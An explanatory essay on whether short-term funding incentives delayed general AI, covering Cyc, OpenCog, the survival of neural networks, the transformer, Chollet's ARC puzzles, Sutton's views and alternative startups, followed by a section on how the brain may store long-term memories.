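Some projects pursued general AI for decades. The largest was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984 at an industrial research consortium. He estimated that writing down an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the program would know enough to learn the rest by reading. According to Liu in *Cyc*, after 40 years the project had taken 2,000 person-years and $200 million and produced 30 million rules, with no evidence of general intelligence. An extract from Liu's essay in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) adds that Lenat repeatedly predicted an imminent breakthrough. Cyc thus received about as much work as Lenat had estimated it needed, but it did not start learning by itself as he had expected.

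The timing of that work partly supports the incentive argument. *CYC*, a review of the project's first decade, reports about 100 person-years of effort, only 5% of the eventual total. Nearly all the rest came after 1994, when Cyc moved to a private company that had to find customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes the company adapting Cyc for banks and medicine. In one case, Cyc flagged possible insider dealing because an organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and it inferred that they must know each other. Cyc could infer this only because somebody had given it the rule that office neighbours usually know each other. Commercial work may have distracted the company, but it's unlikely to be the main reason Cyc still needed people to write its rules.

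OpenCog, an open-source project that Ben Goertzel pioneered, had the same general aim. The project's own page lists "side quests" in robotics, finance and genomics, the kind of detour that people who blame incentives would expect. But *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), which describes the project's successor, attributes the slow start to computers and data that were too limited for rapid experiments, so progress came mostly from thinking about what intelligence is. More money would have bought more computers, but at the prices of the time, not enough to experiment as researchers do now.

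These were the two projects that a patient funder looking for AGI would have been most likely to find, and neither became the basis for today's most general systems. That doesn't prove that their approaches could never work, especially in the case of OpenCog, which never had a budget like DARPA's.

### How neural networks survived

Neural networks are the best evidence that long-term funding matters. By the 1980s most AI researchers had given up on them. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that the major textbooks of the time covered only symbolic AI, and that one from 1983 dismissed in two sentences networks that learn from a random starting point.

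Geoffrey Hinton kept working on neural networks. He moved to the University of Toronto in 1987, and CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, quotes him as saying that he came partly because it had offered him a fellowship. According to Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, CIFAR and a Canadian government research council supported his work when many people doubted it and money for the field was often scarce. In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme on learning in brains and machines, which Hinton led for ten years. Yann LeCun was an early member. The programme's first summer school, in 2005, had 28 students.

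In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a convolutional network they had trained on two graphics cards made for video games. Technology companies soon began to spend heavily on neural networks, and language models grew out of that boom.

CIFAR wrote this history itself and emphasises its own part. Even so, the episode fits the incentive argument well. A funder that did not demand products helped keep a small group working on an unfashionable method, and that method led to today's most general AI systems. The episode also gives some support to the neuroscience side, because the programme's stated aims included finding out how the brain learns and using those insights to build machines.

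The example is less useful as a guide for funders, because everyone now knows which method won. If funders had given patient grants to twenty neglected approaches and one had succeeded, people would talk about that one, and the other nineteen would look like Cyc. Patient funding may still be worthwhile at those odds, since the grants are small and the potential benefit is enormous, but a funder in 1987 could not have known which grant would matter.

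### The transformer came from translation

The most important step after 2012 came from machine translation, a much more ordinary kind of research. The task is narrow, with obvious customers, plenty of data and a standard way to score results. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio improved a recurrent translation network by adding attention. In 2017 a team at Google found it could drop the recurrent part and rely on attention. The team's paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, presented the new model, the transformer, mainly through its scores on translating English into German and French. The team trained its best model for three and a half days on eight graphics processors.

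The Google team's work is hard to reconcile with the complaint about incentives, because a narrow goal led to a general method. The team was trying to beat an existing benchmark on a commercially useful task, which Voss and Jovanović regard as the kind of work that leads researchers away from AGI. The quickest way to get a better score was a method that works on almost any kind of data.

Long-term funding still played a part, since Bengio had helped to found the CIFAR programme ten years before his group's work on attention. Translation was not always easy to fund either, and American funding for it largely ended after a critical report by a government panel in 1966, as Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM. Making full use of the transformer also took a company with a general aim. From 2018, OpenAI trained larger and larger transformers to predict text of every kind.

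### How much sooner it could have happened

We can't test how AI would have developed with more patient funders, but the price of computing puts some limits on what they could have achieved. The table estimates what the computation for two systems would have cost in earlier years. The starting costs are an assumed $1,000 for the graphics cards used for the 2012 image network and Levin and Maas's figure of $12 million for training GPT-3 in 2020. Because the real price of computing fell unevenly, the table shows results for two rates of decline.

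| Illustration: cost of the same computation | Price halves every two years | Price halves every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 image network, ten years earlier | $32,000 | $1 million |
| 2012 image network, twenty years earlier | $1 million | $1 billion |
| GPT-3, ten years earlier | $384 million | $12 billion |
| GPT-3, twenty years earlier | $12 billion | $13 trillion |

On either assumption, a government that believed in neural networks could have paid for the 2012 result in 2002, but money alone would not quite have been enough. The network also needed more than a million labelled photographs, which were hard to collect before the web, and some training methods that researchers had not yet worked out. With more researchers, the field would probably have found those methods sooner, so short-term funding may have delayed the revival of neural networks by several years.

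Short-term funding is much less likely to have delayed general AI by decades. A system like GPT-3 would have been extremely expensive in 2010 and out of reach for almost anyone in 2000. Much of what made it affordable came from people with no interest in AGI. Gamers paid for the development of graphics cards, and ordinary web users wrote the text that language models learn from. An AI funder could not easily have sped up either process.

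Nobody can know whether patient funders would have chosen neural networks, either. In the 1980s the leading experts recommended symbolic AI, and a larger, steadier DARPA programme would probably have followed their advice. To speed up progress by more than a few years, funders would have needed both patience and a good reason to back a method that most of the field had rejected.

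## Whether today's investment narrows research to one method

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the best-funded laboratories in the world, openly pursue AGI using neural networks, a method most of the field once rejected. Hardly anyone now complains that AGI lacks funding, but critics say that nearly all the money goes to one kind of neural network, the large language model, and that the investment boom is delaying AGI if AGI needs something else.

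### The size of the boom

Alphabet alone plans to spend about $205 billion on AI in 2026, more than two and a half times Levin and Maas's yearly figure for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

Public research budgets are far smaller than corporate spending on AI. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in Science in 2023 that American government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, while companies around the world spent more than $340 billion. The National Science Foundation, which funds American university research across the sciences, has a budget of roughly $9 billion a year.

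These figures exaggerate the gap in research spending, because much of the companies' money buys computers that serve customers, while a university grant mostly pays people. However, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that even top research universities have only a fraction of the computing power that many companies use, and they think this gives companies an advantage in setting the field's goals.

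Commercial aims have affected the definition of AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it by the ability to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also cite press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a stricter condition, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A company that measured its progress this way would have little reason to spend ten years on a method that produced nothing to sell.

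### Chollet's five to ten years

François Chollet made the best-known version of the new complaint on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024. He said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by probably five to ten years, partly because it had caused the leading laboratories to stop publishing their research, and partly because it had set off excitement about language models that "sucked the oxygen out of the room". Chollet considers language models an off-ramp on the path to AGI, so in his view most of the new money is going to the wrong method.

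Secrecy would slow research even if funders divided their money perfectly. Mike Knoop, who launched a prize with Chollet, said on the same programme that OpenAI had published no technical detail about GPT-4, whereas researchers had arrived at the transformer by sharing their work. When laboratories keep their findings secret, their rivals have to rediscover them. Secrecy also makes the complaint about language models harder to check, because outsiders can't see what else the laboratories are trying.

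Chollet's estimate of a five-to-ten-year delay is hard to defend. ChatGPT had launched only 19 months before the interview, so most of the delay had to be a forecast of how long the field would take to recover. The estimate also conflicts with the AI Futures Project's view that AI may outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that happens, a five-year delay would mean that such an AI could otherwise have existed by about the end of 2022, when ChatGPT had just launched.

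Chollet also said that about a thousandth as many people worked on AI in 2015 or 2016, but that progress was faster because they explored more directions. Taken literally, that figure weakens his case, because if 99% of today's researchers work on language models, the other 1% are still ten times as many people as the whole field had then. He was surely speaking loosely, and a headcount would not show whether the most talented researchers had moved to language models. Still, the share of researchers working on other methods can fall steeply without their number falling.

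### A puzzle test that language models were supposed to fail

Chollet could test his view with ARC, a collection of small visual puzzles he had published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a pattern changed by a rule, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new pattern. Most people find the puzzles easy. Because each one is meant to be new, a program should not be able to solve it by remembering similar ones.

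ARC attracted little attention for years, and Chollet's explanation resembles Voss and Jovanović's complaint about benchmarks. He thinks researchers take up a benchmark once someone makes a first breakthrough on it, because they can then publish papers that beat the first team. Nobody had made one on ARC. He also said that large laboratories had tried the puzzles, got bad results and published nothing. The first contest, in 2020, offered about $20,000. By 2024 Chollet and Knoop had raised the prize pool to over $1 million, including $500,000 for the first team to reach 85% under strict limits on computing power.

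In the interview, Chollet said that existing technology had plateaued and that ARC would require new ideas. Six months later, OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5% on ARC in a setting that used 172 times as much computing power as its standard one. In a response quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, Chollet called the result a surprising and important step, noted that the best GPT models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5%, and said that all intuition about AI capabilities would need to change.

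The o3 model counts against the claim that money for language models leaves no room for new ideas, since it came from a company that sells language models. Chollet can fairly reply that o3 was not just a larger version of the models he had criticised. He had said that a successful system would combine learned knowledge with a deep search for solutions, and o3 worked through a problem at length before it answered. But even if he was right about the missing idea, he was wrong to expect that companies selling language models would not pursue it.

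### Sutton and the laboratory in Edmonton

DeepMind opened its first international research office in Edmonton in 2017, in partnership with the University of Alberta, where Richard Sutton taught. Google decided in January 2023 to close the office. Sutton told Kennedy-Glans (2023), in *Edmonton AI guru Rich Sutton has lost his DeepMind*, that the closure would shift DeepMind away from reinforcement learning and towards things like language models. He expected people to see this as a mistake in the long run, but said he did not claim to know what business decisions a company should make.

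He wanted to replace the laboratory with a non-profit for pure research. People and companies would donate because they wanted the research done "rather than making money out of it", so the researchers could publish everything and would not need patents. He agreed that this was a good description of OpenAI before it became commercial. In *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, published by Stratechery in 2025, Altman recalled that his company had been "like a research lab" three years earlier.

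Sutton thinks fashion as well as money keeps researchers on one method. In Patel's September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, he called the field "subject to bandwagons and fashions". John Carmack, a game programmer who founded the AGI company Keen Technologies, had made a similar point in a 2023 announcement by Amii, Alberta's machine intelligence institute. He said AI was "awash in capital" but that fashions might still hinder important breakthroughs. Sutton planned to argue in an invited talk at NeurIPS 2025, one of the field's main conferences, that AI had become a huge industry and had to an extent lost its way.

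A fashion differs from an incentive because people who follow a fashion may sincerely believe in it. In *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, the psychologist Gary Marcus blames the belief that scaling would be enough, which he says shaped research, investment and even government policy. His claim that the idea was dead looks premature after the mathematical results of 2026, but his account of its influence does not depend on that claim. If the critics are right about fashion, more patient funding would help only if the funders also held unfashionable views.

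Reinforcement learning remained in use after DeepMind left Edmonton, and developers now train language models with it. But these models stop learning once they are released, so Sutton can still say that the industry adopted his method but not his goal.

### Why a product can lock a laboratory in

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have since founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that keep learning. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab* quotes Sutton as saying that today's deep learning methods need fundamentally new ideas instead of more tweaks.

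In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Javed says that a team exploring a really different method will almost certainly see its results get worse before they get better. He argues that the large laboratories are too tied to a product to pursue such a method. He also says he sees no one in other research groups who believes his kind of efficient learning is possible, which suggests that disbelief may be as much of an obstacle as money.

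An invented example using the earlier scaling formula can illustrate his point. The established method starts with an error of 4, which falls by about 11% with every tenfold increase in computing power. The new method starts with an error of 5, but its error falls by about 16% each time.

| Illustration: computing power | Error, established method | Error, new method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
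| 100 | 3.18 | 3.54 |
| 10,000 | 2.52 | 2.51 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1.77 |

The new method performs worse than the old one until computing power reaches about 7,500 times the starting level. Someone who compared the two only at 100 times that level would drop the method that eventually performs better. Until the new method catches up, a laboratory with customers would have to sell a worse product or pay for both methods.

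A careful researcher could avoid that mistake by comparing how fast each method's error falls. Between 1 and 100, the new method's error drops by 29% and the established method's by 20%, so a few small experiments would show which was improving faster. The lock-in is therefore strongest for methods that show no advantage, not even faster improvement, until they are large or until several missing parts work together. Sutton's plan may be one of these. He thinks continual learning, the second of its 12 steps, would make most of the others possible.

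OpenAI's leaders dispute the idea that products determine all of the company's research. According to a summary by Ernest Chiang, its chief scientist says the company deliberately sets aside a very large share of its computing power for the most scalable approaches to general intelligence, even when this is not the most efficient use at the time. In the same summary, the chief scientist says the company's long-term research has gradually separated from its plans for ChatGPT. Core Memory Podcast's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) describes how Mark Chen, the chief research officer, ranks about 300 projects in a laboratory of 500 people.

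The 300 projects could take varied approaches or could all be attempts to improve the same kind of model, and OpenAI publishes too little for outsiders to tell. Its chief scientist's preference for "the most scalable" approaches would by itself exclude a method that nobody yet knows how to scale.

### What studies of research papers have measured

In *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos tried to measure the variety of AI research directly. They used software to sort papers on the preprint server arXiv by topic, then tracked how evenly the papers were spread across topics and how much the topics differed.

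A simple way to measure how evenly papers are spread across topics is to square each topic's share, add the squares and divide 1 by the total. Ten equal topics give a score of 10. If one topic grows to 55% and the other nine shrink to 5% each, the score falls to about 3, although researchers are still working on all ten.

Klinger and colleagues found that the variety of AI research had stopped growing in the years before 2020. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range than university papers but were more influential, and company researchers tended to specialise in deep learning that needed a lot of data and computing power. Ahmed and colleagues later found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, and that about 70% of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

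Both studies end before ChatGPT, so they can't show how the language-model boom affected the variety of research. They also can't separate the effect of money from the effect of success. Deep learning began winning contests at about the time variety stopped growing, and researchers who care only about what works would have moved to it without corporate encouragement. Narrowing can also be a sign of progress, as it was when chemists gave up on phlogiston. To show that AI has narrowed too much, a study would have to find that researchers were leaving other methods before anyone had tested them properly, which is much harder to measure than the range of topics.

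Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue from history that investment can narrow research to one method. They count the long neglect of deep learning as a case of the goal lottery, their name for goals that win through incentives or luck, and warn that falling variety in research today may be a sign of a similar mistake. Hardware was part of the luck, and they cite a 2021 argument by Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, that deep learning revived largely because chips that could do many calculations in parallel had become widely available. Companies are now buying those chips in enormous numbers, which makes methods that suit them cheaper to pursue and other methods relatively more expensive.

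But they recommend spreading computing power over many goals instead of investing most of it in AGI, while Chollet wants more people to try other routes to AGI. They are even sceptical of ARC, because they think a heavily publicised puzzle test may just give researchers another score to chase.

### The money for other methods

Investors have begun to fund alternatives. The largest sum in the table below went to Flourish, a company that hopes to build AI that uses much less energy by learning from the brain. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), the company is valued at $2.5 billion, and about a fifth of the funding came from Amazon founder Jeff Bezos. Flourish plans to run its own neuroscience laboratory, with electron microscopes, to study structures such as cortical columns, groups of neurons that many researchers think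 are important for processing information.

Hooker has also founded a company, Adaption Labs, which aims to build AI that needs less computing power, according to Kahn (2026) in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*. NeoCognition is developing agents that learn a speciality on the job, according to The Next Web's *NeoCognition raises $40M seed to build AI agents that specialise through experience*.

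| Company | Money raised | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Keen Technologies | $20 million (2022) | Agents that learn by acting over time |
| NeoCognition | $40 million | Agents that learn a speciality through experience |
| Adaption Labs | $50 million (2026) | AI that uses less computing power |
| Flourish | $500 million (2026) | Brain-inspired AI that uses less energy |

The total is $610 million, about what Alphabet plans to spend every 26 hours in 2026. The list is incomplete. Yann LeCun has also founded a company to pursue other methods, as has David Silver, the former student of Sutton's who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo. But even if all such companies had raised a total of $5 billion, that would be less than 2.5% of what Alphabet alone plans to spend in a year. Some of the alternatives may also be less different than they sound, since an agent that learns on the job could still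 contain a language model.

These sums show that some funders will support work other than language models, but funding could still be extremely lopsided. The money went mostly to people with famous names or long careers in the industry, and a little-known researcher with the same ideas might have raised nothing.

The investors also don't seem to have become much more patient. Flourish reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years, the short end of the five to ten years the investors in Prague said they could wait. Although the company was founded to study neurons, in the meantime it plans to put a model that learns continuously on consumer devices, and it is talking to a chipmaker about a processor to run it. Its stated aim is lower energy use, which is a different problem from general intelligence.

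Whether the funding is too small depends on what it has to pay for. New ideas can be cheap to test, as the 2012 image network and the original transformer were. Javed says Oak Lab will start with a very small team because a new colleague has to see the problem as the founders do, so a billion dollars would not help it much at first.

Proving that an idea beats language models could cost far more than the first experiment. In the example of the two methods, the new method overtakes the old one at about 7,500 times the starting computing power. If the first experiment costs $1,000, reaching that point would cost $7.5 million, which any of the four companies could pay. If the first experiment costs $100,000, reaching it would cost $750 million, more than the four have raised together. Small companies can probably find out whether an idea is promising, but they may need a large laboratory or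 a second round of investment to show that it is better.

### When it is reasonable to back one method

Bob McGrew, who used to run research at OpenAI, argues in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that no new method is needed. If he is right, money spent on alternatives is mostly wasted, and the lopsided funding that Chollet complains about reflects good judgement.

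Someone can accept part of McGrew's view and still want more variety. Suppose language models have a 60% chance of leading to AGI, and ten other methods each have a 3% chance if somebody spends $100 million on them. If all these chances are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten works is about 26%. Funding them all would cost $1 billion and raise the overall chance of success from 60% to just over 70%. Another billion for language models, which already receive hundreds of billions, would be very unlikely to do as much. Even if language models had a 95% chance of success, the ten other methods would add more than a percentage point.

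The 3% figure is the weak part of this argument, because no one knows the real odds for a method that has never worked. The ten methods might also depend on the same missing discovery and so tend to fail together. And a company that expects its language models to do AI research within a year or two has a reason to wait, since those models might test all ten ideas faster and more cheaply than ten teams of people. That reason disappears if the models are good at improving systems like themselves but bad at identifying a promising different approach while it still gives worse results than existing ones.

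## What is not known about how the brain stores memories

Flourish plans to look for new AI methods in the brain, and memory is an obvious place to start. GPT-5 could not store new long-term memories, while a mouse can remember for weeks that it got an electric shock in a particular box. If neuroscientists knew how the mouse does this, engineers might be able to copy it. Most neuroscientists think they know roughly where such memories are, but they disagree about what physically holds the information.

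### The standard account

On the standard account, experience strengthens or weakens synapses, the connections between neurons, and a memory is a pattern of these changes across a group of neurons. Neuroscientists call the physical trace of a memory an engram. According to *What is memory?* (Poo and colleagues, 2016), the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that memories reside in "cell assemblies", groups of neurons whose connections have grown stronger because they were active at the same time. Suppose some neurons respond to the smell of a bakery and others to the sight of its street. If both groups are often active together, the connections between them strengthen, and later the smell alone can bring the street to mind.

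In 1973 Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo reported a process that could store memories in the brain. They sent rapid bursts of electrical pulses into the hippocampus of anaesthetised rabbits, and for hours afterwards a single pulse produced a larger response than before. Neuroscientists call this lasting increase long-term potentiation (LTP). Slow stimulation can cause a lasting decrease.

Many synapses use the chemical glutamate to pass on signals, and the receiving neuron has two main kinds of receptor for it. AMPA receptors open when glutamate arrives, which helps make the neuron fire. NMDA receptors open fully only if the receiving neuron is already active, so they detect when both neurons are active together. They then let in calcium, which sets off reactions that add AMPA receptors to the synapse, so the neuron responds more strongly the next time glutamate arrives. The spine, a tiny bulge on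 the receiving neuron that holds the synapse, also grows.

Researchers have struggled to show that long-term potentiation (LTP) stores memories. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (Gershman, 2022) points out that drugs that block NMDA receptors stop animals from learning to navigate a water maze, but not if the animals have had some training beforehand. Several kinds of mutant mouse have poor LTP in the hippocampus and still learn the maze normally.

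### Turning a memory on with light

*Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall* (Liu, Ramirez and colleagues, 2012) tested whether a particular group of cells could produce a memory. The researchers used mice in which recently active neurons make a protein that causes them to fire under blue light. A drug in the food blocked this labelling, so the researchers could choose which experience to label.

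The mice first spent five days getting used to one box, where they rarely froze, with or without the light. The researchers then stopped the drug for two days and gave the mice foot shocks in a different box. This labelled the neurons in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, that were active in that second box. The researchers then put the mice back on the drug and returned them to the first box, where they had never been shocked. The mice froze when the light came on, as frightened mice do.

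When light activated the labelled cells, the mice froze about 15% of the time, compared with about 60% for mice that return to a box where they got a shock. The figure rose to about 25% when the researchers shortened the labelling period so that fewer irrelevant cells were labelled, and to about 35% when they stimulated both sides of the brain. The light had no such effect on mice that had visited the second box without a shock, or on mice whose labelled cells lacked the light-sensitive protein. It also had no such effect when the cells had been labelled in a harmless third box, even though the mice had received shocks elsewhere.

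In an experiment, activating the right cells with light was enough to make a mouse behave as if it remembered. This does not show which part of those cells holds the memory, because the light makes each neuron fire as a whole, with all its synapses and molecules.

Cardozo, de Sousa and colleagues (2025) tested the synapses more directly in *Synaptic potentiation of engram cells is necessary and sufficient for context fear*. They studied the amygdala, a region important for fear. After mice had learned to fear a box, the synapses onto neurons that were active during the learning were stronger, while those onto neighbouring neurons were not, and the change lasted at least a week. The team also gave the active neurons a mutant enzyme that weakens synapses. These mice still remembered the box four hours after training, before much of the enzyme had built up, but remembered it much less well a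 week later.

The team also gave mice a memory of something that had not happened. The mice visited a box on one day and got a shock on another, so they had no reason to connect the two. The researchers labelled the neurons active on each occasion and stimulated them with 100 flashes of light a second, a rate known to cause LTP. The mice then feared the box, and stimulation at one flash a second removed the fear.

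This is some of the best evidence for the standard account. But the mice learned only to associate a box with fear, and critics of the account mostly doubt that synapses can store facts, such as how long after a signal the shock will come.

### Memories that survive without stronger synapses

If stronger synapses hold a memory, a drug that prevents the strengthening should destroy it. In 2015 Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory tested this with anisomycin, which stops cells making the proteins that synapses seem to need to stay stronger. The researchers injected it into mice just after a shock. The next day, in the box where they had been shocked, these mice froze much less than undrugged mice, and their engram cells had neither stronger synapses nor extra spines. But when the researchers shone light on those cells, the drugged mice froze as much as the others, though without the light they still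 seemed to have forgotten.

The drugged engram cells still connected more often to engram cells in the next part of the hippocampus than to other cells there. The laboratory concluded that the memory is stored in which cells connect to each other, while strong synapses help a natural reminder, such as the sight of the box, reach the engram cells. This conclusion changes only part of the standard account, because a memory would still be a pattern of connections.

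Gisquet-Verrier and Riccio (2016), in *Rehebbilitating Memory*, agree that the drug interferes with retrieval but dispute that a lack of changes in the cells is the reason. Gershman cites experiments in which another dose of such a drug brought the memory back. An animal that felt drugged soon after learning something may remember it better when it feels that way again.

The strength of the treatment may matter too. *Comprehensive protein synthesis inhibition impairs natural and artificial memory recall* (Kim, Hong and Kaang, 2026) compared anisomycin alone with a mixture of anisomycin and a second drug that blocks protein production in another way. Mice given anisomycin alone forgot the box but froze under the light, as in 2015, while mice given the mixture did not freeze under the light either. Kim and colleagues suggest that anisomycin alone stops the synapses between engram cells from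 growing, while the mixture also stops new ones from forming. That would fit the idea that memories lie in the pattern of connections, but the team did not examine the synapses in this experiment. They also aimed the light at the ends of hippocampal fibres in the amygdala, so freezing depended on the synapses there, and a memory stored elsewhere could have survived undetected.

Light can also recover memories that mice have forgotten naturally. Mice, like people, forget much of what they learn in infancy. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* (2023), researchers labelled neurons in 17-day-old mice as they learned to fear a box. Shining light on those neurons when the mice were adults, at 63 days old, made the mice freeze. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026), a review, lists another study with the same result. Forgetting can evidently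 be a failure to retrieve a memory that the brain still stores.

### Synapses that do not last

Synapses change so fast that it is hard to see how they could hold a memory for decades. According to the studies Gershman collects, most spines in the auditory cortex grow or shrink at least twofold within three weeks, and new spines replace most of the old ones in the same period. In the hippocampus, a spine lasts one to two weeks. If spines there lasted two weeks on average and each had the same chance of disappearing every day, only about one in 200 billion would survive a year. Much of this change seems unrelated to learning.

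Defenders of the standard account have several replies. Some spines in the cortex last for months, and the brain may gradually move memories there from the hippocampus. Two connected neurons usually share several synapses, so their connection can survive while the brain replaces those synapses one at a time. Replay could strengthen fading connections. *Memory Synapses Are Defined by Distinct Molecular Complexes* proposes that special groups of molecules mark the synapses that belong to a memory and maintain the changes in them.

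Gershman doubts the standard account, but he thinks it is compatible with the ordinary turnover of synapses. He finds it harder to reconcile with memories that survive more drastic changes. A fruit fly loses many of its synapses as it turns from a larva into an adult, yet the adult still avoids a smell it learned to avoid as a larva. Ground squirrels lose 50 to 65% of their synapses when they hibernate and regrow them within two hours of waking. They seem to keep at least some of their memories, though the studies disagree.

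### A neuron that learns a time interval

The most direct evidence that a single neuron can store a fact comes from the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps time movements. If a puff of air to the eye regularly follows a cue, an animal learns to blink just before the puff. Neurons called Purkinje cells trigger the blink by pausing their activity. On the standard account, other neurons send the Purkinje cell a changing pattern of signals that works like a clock, and the cell learns by weakening the synapses that are active at the right moment.

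In an experiment that Gershman describes, Johansson and colleagues tested whether Purkinje cells could learn an interval when their input stayed the same throughout it. They worked on ferrets without a functioning cerebrum and stimulated the same incoming fibres every 10 milliseconds. After 200 to 800 milliseconds, they stimulated the fibre that normally signals the air puff. The Purkinje cells still learned to pause at the right time. All the stimulated synapses had received the same steady signal, so weakening them equally could not have set the timing of the pause. Gershman concludes that the cell stored the interval inside itself.

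The result is striking, but it involves intervals of less than a second in a highly specialised cell. It does not show that people store facts, such as a friend's birthday, in the same way.

### Facts inside cells

According to Gershman, the psychologist Randy Gallistel believes that the brain stores facts, such as distances and durations, in molecules inside neurons, and that changes in synapses play no part in storage. Gallistel argues that a brain can only calculate with a quantity that it has stored in a usable form. For example, an animal that knows its food is 40 metres north of its nest, and that it has already gone 10 metres north, can work out that it has 30 metres to go. The strength of a synapse is a poor record of a distance or a duration because it may depend on how often and how recently two neurons were active close together in time, and on the gap between them, and the receiving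 neuron cannot separate these factors.

Animals seem to calculate with stored times. In a 1995 experiment, animals learned that an outcome came five seconds after a cue ended. The experimenters then played a second cue straight after the first. The animals responded more strongly to the second cue, although only the first had ever come before the outcome. This makes sense if they had stored the five seconds and worked out that the second cue fell closer to the outcome.

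Language models are evidence against the strongest version of Gallistel's argument. They store a vast number of facts, including dates and distances, as connection weights. The network as a whole can produce a date even though no single weight holds it. Gallistel's supporters can fairly reply that a model usually has to be trained on a fact many times, whereas an animal that falls ill 12 hours after a sweet drink can learn from that one experience to avoid the drink.

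Cells contain molecules that could store facts. RNA, which carries genetic instructions, is a chain of units called nucleotides. There are four kinds, so each nucleotide can store two bits of information. Cells also attach chemical marks to their DNA. Thirty sites that can each be marked or unmarked have 2³⁰ possible patterns, more than a billion.

There is much less evidence that neurons use these molecules as a memory code. In 2018 researchers took RNA from sea slugs that had been trained with shocks and injected it into untrained slugs, which then reacted more strongly to touch, as the trained slugs did. But the injection also made the slugs' sensory neurons easier to excite, so the RNA may have made the slugs more sensitive without carrying information about any event. Hundreds of earlier attempts to transfer memories between rodents gave unreliable results, and by one count only about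 half worked. Nobody has found a code that relates a pattern of RNA or DNA marks to something an animal knows.

### Gershman's two stores

Gershman proposes that the brain stores information both in synapses and in molecules inside neurons, for different purposes. The molecules would hold a model of how the world produces what we see and hear. The synapses would hold a learned shortcut for inferring the probable cause of what we see and hear.

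Suppose a doctor knows only two causes of a cough. A cold affects 10% of people and makes half of them cough, while a rarer infection affects 1% and makes 90% of them cough. Out of 1,000 people, 50 cough because of a cold and 9 because of the infection, so the chance that a coughing patient has a cold is about 85%. A doctor who has seen many patients no longer works this out and just thinks "probably a cold". If an epidemic then raises the infection rate to 10%, the doctor has to update only one fact, but the shortcut is now wrong because about 64% of coughing patients have the infection.

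Gershman connects the two stores with an equation from statistics:

log *p*(*x*) = *D* − *F*

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of the sensory input, *D* measures how far the brain's estimate of the causes is from the exact answer, and *F* is called free energy. The left-hand side does not depend on the estimate, so any change to the estimate that lowers *F* must lower *D* by the same amount. The brain usually cannot calculate the exact answer, but it can try to lower *F*. Gershman suggests that changes in synapses and changes in molecules both lower *F*.

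His theory would explain why drugged mice seem to forget and then freeze under the light. The drug would have damaged the shortcut in the synapses but left the facts stored inside the cells intact. But he calls the theory a sketch, and it needs machinery that nobody has found. For example, a molecule might have to take a strand of RNA and the signals arriving at the cell as inputs, and output how probable that combination is.

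### What would settle the question

Abraham, Jones and Glanzman wrote in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (2019) that most studies support a role for synapses but that conclusive evidence was still missing. One reason is that many experiments measure only whether an animal freezes in fear. Freezing is consistent with both the theory that synapses store memories and the theory that molecules do, because a mouse needs working synapses to act on a memory even if molecules store it.

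Tests of more detailed memories would be more useful. Suppose researchers trained some animals to expect a puff of air after 300 milliseconds and others after 600. If they could turn a 300-millisecond memory into a 600-millisecond one by altering molecules inside neurons, without changing any synapses, Gallistel would be right at least about that kind of memory. If someone who did not know how each animal had been trained could work out its interval from a map of its synapses alone, that would be strong evidence for the synaptic theory. A failure in either experiment would be weaker evidence, because the researchers might have altered the wrong molecules or made too coarse a map.

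Another approach would be to reverse every synaptic change that came with learning and see whether the memory returned in full detail. Researchers cannot do this with current methods, because they would have to be sure they had reversed every change.

### What neuroscientists believe

Poo and colleagues said in 2016 that there was a "clear consensus" that engrams lie in particular groups of synapses. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) gives reasons to doubt this. For instance, spines on hippocampal neurons disappear in the cold and come back in the same places when the neurons warm up, yet people keep their memories through operations in which surgeons cool the body deeply and stop the circulation.

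A survey of 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024 included 33 who had published research on engrams or related topics and 279 who had presented work at a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. When asked whether long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular details, 70.5% agreed.

They agreed much less about what this implies. Only 45.6% agreed that someone with perfect techniques could read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a whole brain, even one that included its molecules, and 32.1% disagreed. Many thought this would also require recordings of changing brain activity. The median estimate of the chance that a well-preserved brain would still contain readable memories was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%.

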